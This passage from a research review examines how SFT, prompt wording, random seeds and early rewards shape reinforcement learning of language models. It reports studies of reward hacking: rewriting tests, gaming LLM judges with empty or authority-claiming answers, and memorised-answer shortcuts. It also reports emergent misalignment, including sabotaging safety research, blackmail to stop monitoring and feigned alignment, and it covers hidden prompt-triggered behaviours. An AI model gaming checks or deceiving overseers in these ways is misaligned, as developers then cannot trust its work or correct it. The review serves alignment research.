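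The amount of SFT can matter as well as its content. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to navigate simulated software by clicking icons. Five copies received between one and five passes over the SFT data, followed by the same RL. The copy with one pass began with lower rewards than the others but learned faster and finished with the highest reward. *SignalReasoner* (2026) reports a similar result for a three-billion-parameter model that solves mathematical problems about wireless signals. Starting RL from the last SFT checkpoint led to noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one.

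Both papers suggest that long SFT makes a model's outputs too uniform for RL to explore alternatives. This fits what Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3, whose outputs became much less varied after SFT.

Some of the evidence against long SFT is weaker than it looks. *EvoLM* (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models for between one and 32 passes over the SFT data and found that later RL improved the heavily trained ones less. But a model that has already learned more from SFT has less left to gain, so a smaller improvement doesn't necessarily mean a worse final model. *SPEAR* (2026) divided a fixed set of mathematics problems between SFT and RL, and got the best result with 30% in SFT. A larger SFT share left fewer problems for RL, so the decline beyond 30% could be due to the extra SFT or the reduced RL data.

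Too little SFT before RL can be just as harmful as too much. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model learned separate skills through SFT and then had to combine them during RL. RL achieved little when it started after 1,000 SFT steps, but worked far better after 2,000 and best after about 3,000, with no serious decline after 4,000. The model needed time to master the skills before it could combine them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that models trained only by SFT benefit from many passes over the data, but an early checkpoint can be a better starting point for RL.

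Sometimes it is best to skip SFT. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on demonstrations of written reasoning about videos. On one benchmark, the model's score fell from 67.1 to 64.0, and RL then raised it only to 64.3. Applying RL directly to the original model raised the score to 71.2. The paper points out that such reasoning is often noisy, and that modern base models can already do much of what SFT is supposed to teach.

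### Seeding a disposition: declining to guess

Reflection AI used seed demonstrations to teach Beam to decline factual questions when it doesn't know the answer, which matters for honesty. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards discourage this because they occasionally reward a guess but never reward declining. A reward for declining wouldn't have been enough by itself, because Beam rarely declined before training.

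The researchers generated short factual questions from documents in Beam's pretraining data, such as what year a certain photographer opened a studio in Greenwich Village. An earlier version of Beam answered each question 16 times at six settings of *reasoning effort*, which controls how long the model thinks. If most attempts at a question were refusals to guess and the rest were wrong answers, the researchers used a refusal as a demonstration. If most were correct answers and the rest were refusals, they used a correct answer.

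The final set consisted of 66% refusals and 33% correct answers. It made up only 0.91% of the demonstrations in Beam's SFT data and 0.03% of the tokens. Using Beam's own answers was important because another model can answer different questions, so training on its refusals would lead Beam to decline the wrong ones. The correct answers presumably kept Beam from learning to decline everything.

The earlier version had already been through RL on this skill, so the seed set passed on a tendency that RL had strengthened, much as Cai and colleagues' short demonstrations passed on what their first models had learned.

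For the new round of RL, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If Beam has a probability p of being right, its average reward for answering is p, which is higher than the reward for declining only when p is above 0.5. A developer could make the model more cautious by raising the reward for declining. If that reward were 0.8, for example, answering would give a higher average reward only when p was above 0.8.

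The effect on a group of eight rollouts shows why the seed was necessary:

| Rollouts on one question | Mean reward | Advantage of declining | Advantage of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong | 0 | none to reinforce | 0 |
| 2 decline, 6 wrong | 0.125 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 decline, 6 correct | 0.875 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

RL makes declining more likely on the unfamiliar question in the second row and less likely on the familiar one in the third. In the first row, the reward for declining has no effect because the model doesn't decline in any rollout.

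Reflection AI chose the RL questions to produce such mixed groups. It scored 16 responses to each candidate question and dropped the questions on which every response earned the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and took equal numbers from each. In the low-scoring bands, each question needed at least one response that declined. These questions made up only about 3% of the RL tasks, so Reflection AI wanted as many as possible to provide a useful signal.

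An earlier version of the reward had five levels and also depended on how confident an answer sounded. Beam learned to exploit it because the judge inferred confidence from the wording. The researchers then switched to three levels and made the judge stricter, so that it treated a hedged answer as a refusal to guess.

During RL, Beam made confident errors less often, while its accuracy on questions it knew stayed about the same. Before RL, when Beam had already been trained on the seed demonstrations, 41% of the test questions it declined at low reasoning effort became wrong answers at high effort. After RL, this fell to 12%. The demonstrations had therefore taught Beam to decline questions, but not to do so reliably when it reasoned for longer. The comparison doesn't show how well RL would have worked with a smaller seed set or less carefully chosen questions.

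The disposition also persisted through a later stage of training. The RL described here produced a version of Beam specialised in alignment. Reflection AI then trained the final model to imitate both this version and another specialised in tasks such as programming. On AA-Omniscience, an external test of factual knowledge, the alignment version scored 10.7, the programming version 0.2 and the final model 11.3.

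Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations as well. Reflection AI had to add penalties to the reward used for ordinary conversations to reduce these questions.

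## Does the wording of the training prompt change what RL teaches?

Seed demonstrations change a model's starting behaviour by changing its weights. A developer can also change the starting behaviour by adding an instruction to the prompts during RL. If the instruction makes a rare method more common in the rollouts, the growth law implies that RL will strengthen that method much sooner, even with the same problems and checker.

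The wording can also affect how widely the model applies what it learns. A model that cheats because its instructions allow cheating may behave differently in other situations than one that cheats against its instructions.

### Five instructions for the same problems

In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the same mathematics problems. Before every problem, each copy received its own instruction: reason step by step, write a plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge or list relevant examples. The model had to put this work between matching tags before giving its answer. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the tags properly.

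The researchers then tested each copy on five benchmarks, using the instruction it was trained with. They used another language model to check the responses to four of the benchmarks (811 questions in total) for code, plans and recalled knowledge.

| Instruction during RL | Average score | Code | Plans | Recalled knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 47.0% | 34 | 741 | 662 |
| Write a plan | 45.6% | 23 | 759 | 658 |
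| Write code | 46.6% | 602 | 688 | 640 |
| Recall knowledge | 44.0% | 14 | 722 | 720 |
| List examples | 47.6% | 21 | 704 | 632 |

All five copies improved on the 40.6% that the model scored before RL without any of these instructions. The differences between their scores are small for a single evaluation, especially since one benchmark has only 30 problems. The copies' habits differed mainly in the use of code, since most responses contained plans and recalled knowledge whatever the instruction.

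The difference in code use existed before RL, when the model produced code 704 times with the coding instruction and between 31 and 88 times with the others. The pre-RL counts are only a rough guide because some exceed the number of questions. Each copy kept its instruction during the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the coding copy would write code without it. That copy often solved a problem in prose and then added a code block containing only a comment that no code was necessary, which could still earn the formatting reward.

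A prompt can bring a behaviour into the rollouts, but the reward then determines whether it stays. RL removed one of the habits that an instruction had introduced. The copy instructed to list examples gave them 159 times before RL and 57 times afterwards, no more than the other copies did. It still finished with the highest average score.

The choice of instruction mattered more for two other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, improved from 31.3% to 44.9% with the step-by-step instruction but only to 33.6% with the coding one. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B got worse with both instructions it received, falling from 31.9% to 24.5% with step-by-step reasoning and to 13.2% with planning. The copy trained with the planning instruction scored zero on all three mathematics benchmarks, and its responses averaged nine tokens. It had learned to write the tags without working on the problem, which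 was enough to get half of the reward.

### Templates that suit the model and templates that don't

Developers usually wrap every question in a *template*, fixed text that marks where the question ends and the answer should begin. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with two different templates and with the bare question. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant reasons between tags before it answers. The Qwen-Math template asks for step-by-step reasoning in the format of Qwen's own chat models. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before RL.

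| Template | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| None | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text contained questions followed directly by answers, which would make a question without a template the most familiar format for Qwen. But Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer a question at all when it came in the R1 template.

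The researchers then trained the smaller Qwen model by RL with each template. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached about 40%, despite a large difference in starting accuracy. But the R1 version needed a broad set of questions to reach that level, and levelled off lower with a narrow set. The Qwen-Math template suited the model better, which left less for RL to correct, and its best result came from training on just 8,000 school arithmetic questions, much easier than those in the tests.

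These results also suggest that reported gains from RL can overstate how much new ability the training adds. Simply removing the template would have provided 25 of the 32 percentage points in an improvement from 7.9% to 40%.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

In the experiments described so far, the prompt asked for behaviour the developer wanted. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer instead asks for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it when the request is absent. Two groups developed the method independently and tested it with SFT.

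Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with school mathematics answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers learns both habits. To teach GPT-4.1 only the capitals, they took three steps:

1. They put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the answers unchanged.
2. They fine-tuned the model as usual.
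3. They removed the added prompt before testing the model.

The finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the added prompt asked for capitals instead, the model learned Spanish and almost never used capitals. The method also worked when half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the prompt was added to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

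Tan and colleagues also used the method against *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may express hostility towards humans in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this broad misbehaviour on three datasets, including one of only unusual tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow behaviour without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described general malice and not insecure code.

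A prompt that described a tendency to write code with subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors didn't prevent it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking, which means earning the measured reward without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of four inoculation prompts, the fine-tuned model wrote more correct solutions than the original model, even though all the training solutions were cheats. It could learn the syntax and response format from these examples without learning to cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much less well.

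Small changes in wording can have a large effect. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

### Why the prompt limits what the model learns

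Tan and colleagues suggest that the added prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of answering in Spanish are the sum of a general tendency that applies everywhere and an extra amount that applies only when the added prompt is present. The general tendency starts at −5, which gives Spanish 0.7% of the time. Training continues until the log-odds on the training examples reach +5, or 99.3%, and changes both parts equally whenever both apply.

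| Added prompt | Log-odds at the start | Total increase | Increase in the general tendency | Spanish without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 10 | 10 | 99.3% |
| Unrelated sentence | −5 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| "You always speak in Spanish" | +2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.9% |

The instruction to speak Spanish supplies most of the required log-odds before training starts, and it absorbs half of the remaining change. An unrelated sentence can also absorb half of the change, but it can't supply any of the log-odds beforehand.

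This explanation implies that the best prompt is the one that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing prompts this way. Across four settings, the correlation between a prompt's effect on the model before fine-tuning and its success as an inoculation prompt ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed in a fifth setting, where none of the prompts made Qwen-2-7B cheat before fine-tuning, yet they still protected it against learning to cheat. That version of the model had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so from the training examples, after which the prompts could take effect.

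In the simple model, inoculation can also weaken a wanted trait, such as writing in capital letters. Capitals are just as unexpected with the instruction to speak Spanish as without it, so part of that habit becomes tied to the prompt too. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it learned to write in capitals less fully, but Qwen2.5-7B did not show this side effect.

### Permission to cheat during RL

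In RL, unlike SFT, the model writes its own training answers in response to the prompt, so permission to cheat is likely to make cheating more common in the rollouts. RL then reinforces the cheating, and the question is whether the model learns to cheat only when it has permission.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in programming environments from the company's own training, where a model could pass the tests by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims, as Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). When MacDiarmid and colleagues added a system prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, the models still cheated, but the cheating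 no longer led to broader misalignment. This was the most reliable of the countermeasures they tested.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it by RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so passing them required cheating. The system prompt always included hints about how to cheat. In some runs it also stated that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

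The misalignment score was the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated audit of conversations, and the other two measured how often the model tried to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for misconduct. The five runs without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The system prompt contained hints in both conditions, so the mere presence of a fixed training prompt can't explain the difference.

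Other attempts to reproduce these results have been less clear. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Commenters on the post agreed that the low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to cheat through RL alone did not become broadly misaligned, so an inoculation prompt would have had no broad misalignment to prevent.

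These studies mainly examined how cheating affects a model's other behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the cheating itself depends on the prompt. Each model receives a Countdown problem as two program files, one for its solution and one containing the test. It can solve the problem or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Before RL, the models had learned from demonstrations, about 1% of which showed cheating.

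Ordinary RL then led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to cheat about 96% of the time. In the inoculation experiment, every training prompt ended with a note saying that the environment had a loophole and explaining how to override the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both cheated almost 100% of the time with this note, but the same models hardly ever cheated without it.

The drawback of this protection was that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved fewer problems legitimately early in training, and its performance recovered only partly. This is probably because cheating leaves little to learn from. If all eight rollouts in a group rewrite the test and pass, every advantage is zero, and none of the rollouts gives the model useful practice at arithmetic. The lack of further updates may also help explain why the model's behaviour without the note changed so little.

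Khalifa and colleagues tried two prompts that told the model not to change the test. Both reduced cheating, but neither was a better solution. The share of problems the model really solved levelled off near 40% with the milder wording and fell to zero with the stricter one.

A developer can avoid encouraging the unwanted behaviour by using different prompts for sampling and for the training update. In *recontextualisation*, introduced by Azarbal and colleagues in 2025, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. Training then treats these answers as responses to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The rollouts contain less cheating, and any that remains appears to be a response to the permission in the prompt.

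### Documents don't protect as a prompt does

Inoculation prompting works only if the developer controls the prompts. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could keep the same protection during later training that its developer doesn't control. They generated about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then ran the same RL.

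Before RL began, the documents seemed to have worked, as the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more kindly. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the model that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all above the highest score without the documents, 0.36. The documents also made the model learn to cheat faster.

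Part of this misalignment was present before RL, because the documents alone made the model more likely to act against the monitoring system. The main result remained when Jose and Stastny left out the test of that behaviour. They think the documents may have strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, despite describing reward hacking as harmless.

Documents could still influence what the model learned from RL when they created a new association. Jose and Stastny wrote another set of documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models trained on it adopted those views after they learned to reward hack. In both experiments the model appeared to accept the documents, so a model's stated beliefs don't reliably predict how later training will affect it.

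Inoculation prompts generally still worked on the model trained on the documents, although one became unreliable. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* likewise found no measurable interference between inoculation prompts and pretraining data chosen to make a model better aligned.

### A behaviour hidden behind a prompt

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a study that found the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in RL. A more general problem is that the model retains the unwanted behaviour, and anyone who types the training prompt can bring it back.

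Africa and Holmes fine-tuned three models of around 30 billion parameters on harmful advice and other narrow datasets, using a version of inoculation prompting that mixes in harmless examples. When a user typed the inoculation prompt, between 12% and 32% of the answers were misaligned, excluding cases where the test could not reveal a difference.

A user may trigger the trained behaviour without repeating the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Africa and Holmes cite evidence that sentences resembling the training prompt can trigger the behaviour even when they mean the opposite. A safety test without a system prompt could therefore miss the problem.

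Researchers also disagree about why the method works. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that any fixed training prompt gives part of the effect, because the model ties whatever it learns to the prompt that was present, as with the unrelated sentence in the simple model above. The post tests this by rephrasing the inoculation prompt during training, so that the model can't rely on one exact wording. Both the wanted and the unwanted trait became more common in ordinary use, which suggests that some of the original protection came from the fixed wording.

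The meaning of the prompt must still contribute, since the unrelated instructions in Wichers and colleagues' experiments and the near-copy in Tan and colleagues' did much worse than prompts that described the unwanted behaviour. To measure how much it contributes, a developer needs to compare an inoculation prompt with an unrelated prompt of similar length. Comparing it only with no prompt would exaggerate the benefit of the wording.

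Africa and Holmes propose a way to keep users from bringing the behaviour back. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and train it to represent the unwanted trait, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then use this token as the inoculation prompt and delete it before releasing the model, so nobody can type it. On the same datasets, prompting the model with a description of the unwanted behaviour produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. For Qwen on the dangerous sports advice dataset, the rate fell from 32% to 0.1%.

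The method also worked for emergent misalignment from reward hacking, but it failed for sycophancy and harassment. The method hides the behaviour without removing it. When Africa and Holmes used the weights to search for a system prompt that would restore the behaviour, they partly succeeded with Gemma and OLMo but not with Qwen.

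## Do chance and early rewards decide how a run ends?

Even when a developer fixes the starting model, the reward and the prompts, chance affects which answers the model samples first and often the order of the problems. The rewards for those early answers change what the model samples next.

### The same recipe, run again

RL researchers knew that chance could change how a run ends before they applied RL to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated robot, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) warned that comparisons based on a handful of runs can mislead. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) found that agents can rely too heavily on their earliest experience,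 and that periodically resetting part of the network helps them learn from later experience.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained a small agent from scratch to solve equations step by step. In five runs that differed only in the random seed, three agents learned to solve between 27% and 83% of the test equations, and the other two solved 10% or less. Those two got at least 85% of their successes in training from the easiest class of equation.

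A pretrained language model's scores usually vary less between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) ran RL three times from one SFT checkpoint, with different task orders and sampling, and the models completed 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of tasks similar to those in training. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the scores of a 32-billion-parameter programming model varied by at most half a percentage point across three seeds. With every seed, a stricter filter on the tests used in training also led to more programs that ran out of time or memory.

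Other behaviours vary more between seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning after RL with two rewards, using three seeds for each. The reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the reward for faithful reasoning gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The faithfulness reward has the higher average, but comparing only the third seeds would reverse the ranking. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used three seeds to fine-tune a model to reason in Greek. All three versions reasoned in Greek every time, but the share of responses missing the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

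Chance should matter most for behaviours that are rare at the start. Suppose each update uses 256 rollouts. A behaviour that occurs in half of rollouts will appear about 128 times per update, give or take eight, so every run gets nearly the same signal. A behaviour that occurs once in 2,560 rollouts will take ten updates to appear on average, but in about 10% of runs it will appear in the first update, and in about 5% it will take more than 30. This variation is also why runs near the threshold in the key-and-hammer game could have either outcome.

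In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured how much cheating varied between repeated runs. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems whose prompts mentioned a test function without showing it. The model could write its own version of the function, and it earned full reward if its solution passed either that version or the real tests. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times and recorded the *onset* of cheating, the first update in which at least half of the rollouts cheated.

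To measure variation in the onset of cheating, the researchers repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs into two random halves. The two halves' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average, and by 45% for the most variable recipe. The difference was zero for a recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because cheating never became dominant and they recorded the last update as the onset. A developer who stops training after a fixed number of updates could therefore get a mostly honest model from one run and a mostly cheating one from the next, even if both would eventually cheat.

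Developers can choose the order of the training problems, though they often leave it to chance. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to find four promising orders and then tested them in real runs. Cheating began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. When easy problems came first, it began earlier than with many of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where honest attempts rarely succeed and so compete only weakly with cheating.

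Chance has little effect if cheating is common from the start. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of a model's responses exploited the checker before RL. After 320 training responses per run, that share had risen to an average of 97.8%, and the share of correct responses had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same changes.

### How early rewards narrow a model's options

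Early rewards could have a lasting effect if they remove the alternatives that a model would need later. Researchers often track this loss through the entropy of the model's token choices. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that without explicit control, entropy often collapses early in RL and performance stops improving, as *LightReasoner* (2025) recounts. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the formula that they fitted to their results:

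R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is the model's performance, H is its entropy, and a and b are constants. The highest performance the formula allows is b − a, when the entropy has fallen to zero. If the entropy starts at 1 and falls to 0.2, the model has already made 87% of the possible gain, whatever the values of a and b. If it loses most of its entropy in the first few hundred updates, the formula predicts little further progress.

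Entropy, which measures how varied a model's answers are, falls when the most probable choices earn the highest advantages, and it can rise when improbable ones do. Early success with common methods therefore reduces variety fastest. Suppose a model uses one method 90% of the time and another 10%. If the common method earns more reward, the model's answers become less varied straight away. If the rare method earns more, they become more varied until the model uses each method half the time, and less varied after that.

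The loss of entropy can also reinforce itself. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explains that as the rollouts in a group become more alike, their advantages distinguish between them less well, and training stalls. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three factors that affect entropy, all of which a developer can influence: the clipping threshold, the use of rollouts from older versions of the model, and the diversity of the training data.

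The clipping threshold limits the relative change in a token's probability, so rare tokens can gain little in absolute terms. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the update stops rewarding further increases, whereas a token at 80% can rise to 96%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain more probability.

Falling entropy is not always harmful, because a model that has found the right method should become more certain of it. The formula relates entropy to performance, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the model has settled on the best strategy or merely an adequate one.

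Rewards for formatting could also shape a run early, because they are easy to earn. Suppose half of the reward is for the format and half for the correct answer, as in Taveekitworachai and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that the model initially uses the right format in 50% of its rollouts and gets the answer right in 5%. If the two behaviours develop independently, the growth law implies that the share of rollouts with the right format will initially rise about 28 times as fast as the share with correct answers.

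*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a reward for format alone on questions about charts. The model's reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, but its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. This confirms that a model can learn a format without getting much better at the task. It doesn't establish whether a model learns the format or the task first when the reward covers both.

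Learning the format first can be harmless, because once every rollout in a group has the right format, only correctness affects the advantages. It becomes a problem if the model satisfies the format without doing the task, as the small Qwen model did with its planning tags.

### When the rewards are random

Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random or incorrect rewards substantially raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math, but the gains didn't carry over consistently to other model families. Clay and colleagues recount that Qwen2.5-Math also began to use code in its reasoning more often. These results are more systematic than we would expect if early rewards alone set the direction of a run, because random rewards should then send different runs in different directions.

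This is surprising because a random reward favours no answer on average. Common answers receive more high rewards than rare ones, but also more low ones. Something else in training, possibly the clipping rule, must therefore give the updates a direction. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, which could make a model rely more on whatever it already tends to do.

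Clay and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the training prompts as well as the model. They trained models with random rewards between 0 and 1, using either 100 mathematics prompts or a broad set of 10,000 prompts.

| Starting model | 100 mathematics prompts | 10,000 broad prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics scores could rise; entropy stayed low | Little gain on one mathematics test, a loss on another; entropy jumped at the first update |
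| Olmo 3 after SFT | School arithmetic fell from 86% to about 32%; general knowledge fell from about 65% to 62% | Arithmetic, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed around update 400 |

With the narrow set, both models became or remained more certain of their answers, which helped Qwen and harmed Olmo. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the models' existing mathematical habits. With the broad set, random rewards damaged Olmo's abilities in general. Preference tuning made Olmo more resistant, since entropy began to rise first in the base model, then in the SFT version, and last in the preference-tuned version. The narrow and broad sets differ in both size and subject, so the experiment can't separate the effects of repeating a few prompts and training only on mathematics.

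*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested the effect of the starting model more directly. It trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one with another five billion tokens of training, on exactly the same rollouts and random rewards. The results differed, and lucky samples or rewards can't explain why, because those were identical for both checkpoints.

Some of Qwen's improvement probably came from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, neither model could complete any problems this way.

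Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, while rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the original effect to shortcuts based on memorised answers.

Another part of the apparent gain came from the model learning to work with an unsuitable prompt template, as in the experiments described earlier. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well without its chat template as it did with the template after RL.

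Clay and colleagues got different results from the same Qwen model when they changed the training prompts, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. But both studies suggest that random rewards either bring out what a model already knows or damage it, and neither found that these rewards teach a new ability.

### Changing the reward midway

There is little evidence that an early commitment becomes irreversible in language-model RL. Few experiments change the reward partway through a run, and some of the most relevant results suggest that runs can recover. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued their failed runs, most went on to learn the missing behaviour.

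Beam's habit of asking unnecessary questions had spread from one type of task to ordinary conversations. In response, Reflection AI added two graders to the reward for helpful conversation. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification when Beam could have answered. Reflection AI weighted each penalty by how precisely the grader matched human labels.

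Reflection AI reports that the penalties reduced the unwanted questions, but gives no figures. It also doesn't say whether the penalties corrected a model that already had the habit or prevented a new run from acquiring it. Even so, the habit responded to the reward. It was probably a fairly easy case, because a model that asks needless questions in some conversations will still answer directly in others, and RL can reinforce those direct answers.

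Schulz's two-letter game is a better control because it changed the reward for pairs of identical copies. Earlier training on rewards that depended on the model's answers sped up later learning, and even training on unrelated rewards did little harm. Schulz suggests that a noisy grader may fall between these cases, so the less its scores depend on the model's outputs, the less the training would help with later corrections. Schulz lists larger models and longer training on unrelated rewards among the next things to test.

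In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report the clearest case of a run getting stuck. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using another language model to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a single "{" or a statement that the answer is correct. The researchers used SFT to make the model occasionally produce some of these answers, then ran 300 GRPO updates.

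In all 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the first trick to do so had the highest *exposure*, which is how often the starting model uses the trick multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The first trick had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs, so the model often began with a trick that was common but not the most effective.

Lyu and colleagues then tested whether a more effective trick could take over. They gave the model two tricks and made the less effective one more common. In all four runs, the model took up the more common trick first.

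| Run | Common trick (acceptance rate) | Took hold at update | More effective trick (acceptance rate) | Took hold at update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority (61%) | 60 | Empty explanation (90%) | Never |
| 2 | Claim of authority (61%) | 50 | Empty explanation (90%) | 70 |
| 3 | "{" (69%) | 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 50 |
| 4 | "{" (69%) | 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 170 |

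In runs 2, 3 and 4, the empty explanation, which was the more effective trick, had replaced the more common claim of authority by the end. In run 1, the empty explanation disappeared from the model's outputs before it could spread, and the claim of authority remained. The empty explanation was initially more prevalent in run 1 (0.59%) than in run 2 (0.39%), so a lower starting rate doesn't explain why it disappeared. The two runs used different seeds and slightly different SFT examples, so small early differences probably decided which trick survived.

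A trick spreads when the judge accepts it more often than the average rollout in its group. At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of all responses, so both tricks could spread. Once most rollouts used the claim of authority, the average approached that trick's acceptance rate. After that, another trick could spread only if the judge accepted it more often and the model still produced it.

The same reasoning explains why honest work may not return by itself. The original model solved this study's hard problems about 17% of the time. When most attempts in a group are tricks that the judge accepts 60% of the time, an honest attempt at a hard problem usually earns less than the group's average reward, so RL makes such attempts less likely. Tricks took hold in seven of 12 runs on hard problems but in none of the 12 matching runs on easy problems, which the original model solved about 76%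 of the time.

The tricks earn more under that judge, so this decline of honest work isn't lock-in. Run 1 is closer to lock-in, because the model kept a trick that earned less than the alternative it had lost. But it is a single run of 300 updates, and Lyu and colleagues didn't replace the judge midway to see whether the model would recover.

If a developer corrected the reward at that point, the result would depend on how often the model still produced the behaviour that the new reward favoured. RL could start strengthening it immediately if it appeared in 1% of rollouts, but at 0.01% the developer might first need to reintroduce it with new demonstrations.

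## Why would path dependence matter for alignment?

In the experiments described so far, a developer could read the model's responses and see which strategy it had learned. Telling two models apart is harder if they respond identically throughout training and would behave differently only afterwards. For example, one might share its developers' aims while the other only acts as if it did. The reward can't favour either one, so something else about training has to determine which one results.

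### Equal scores, different motives

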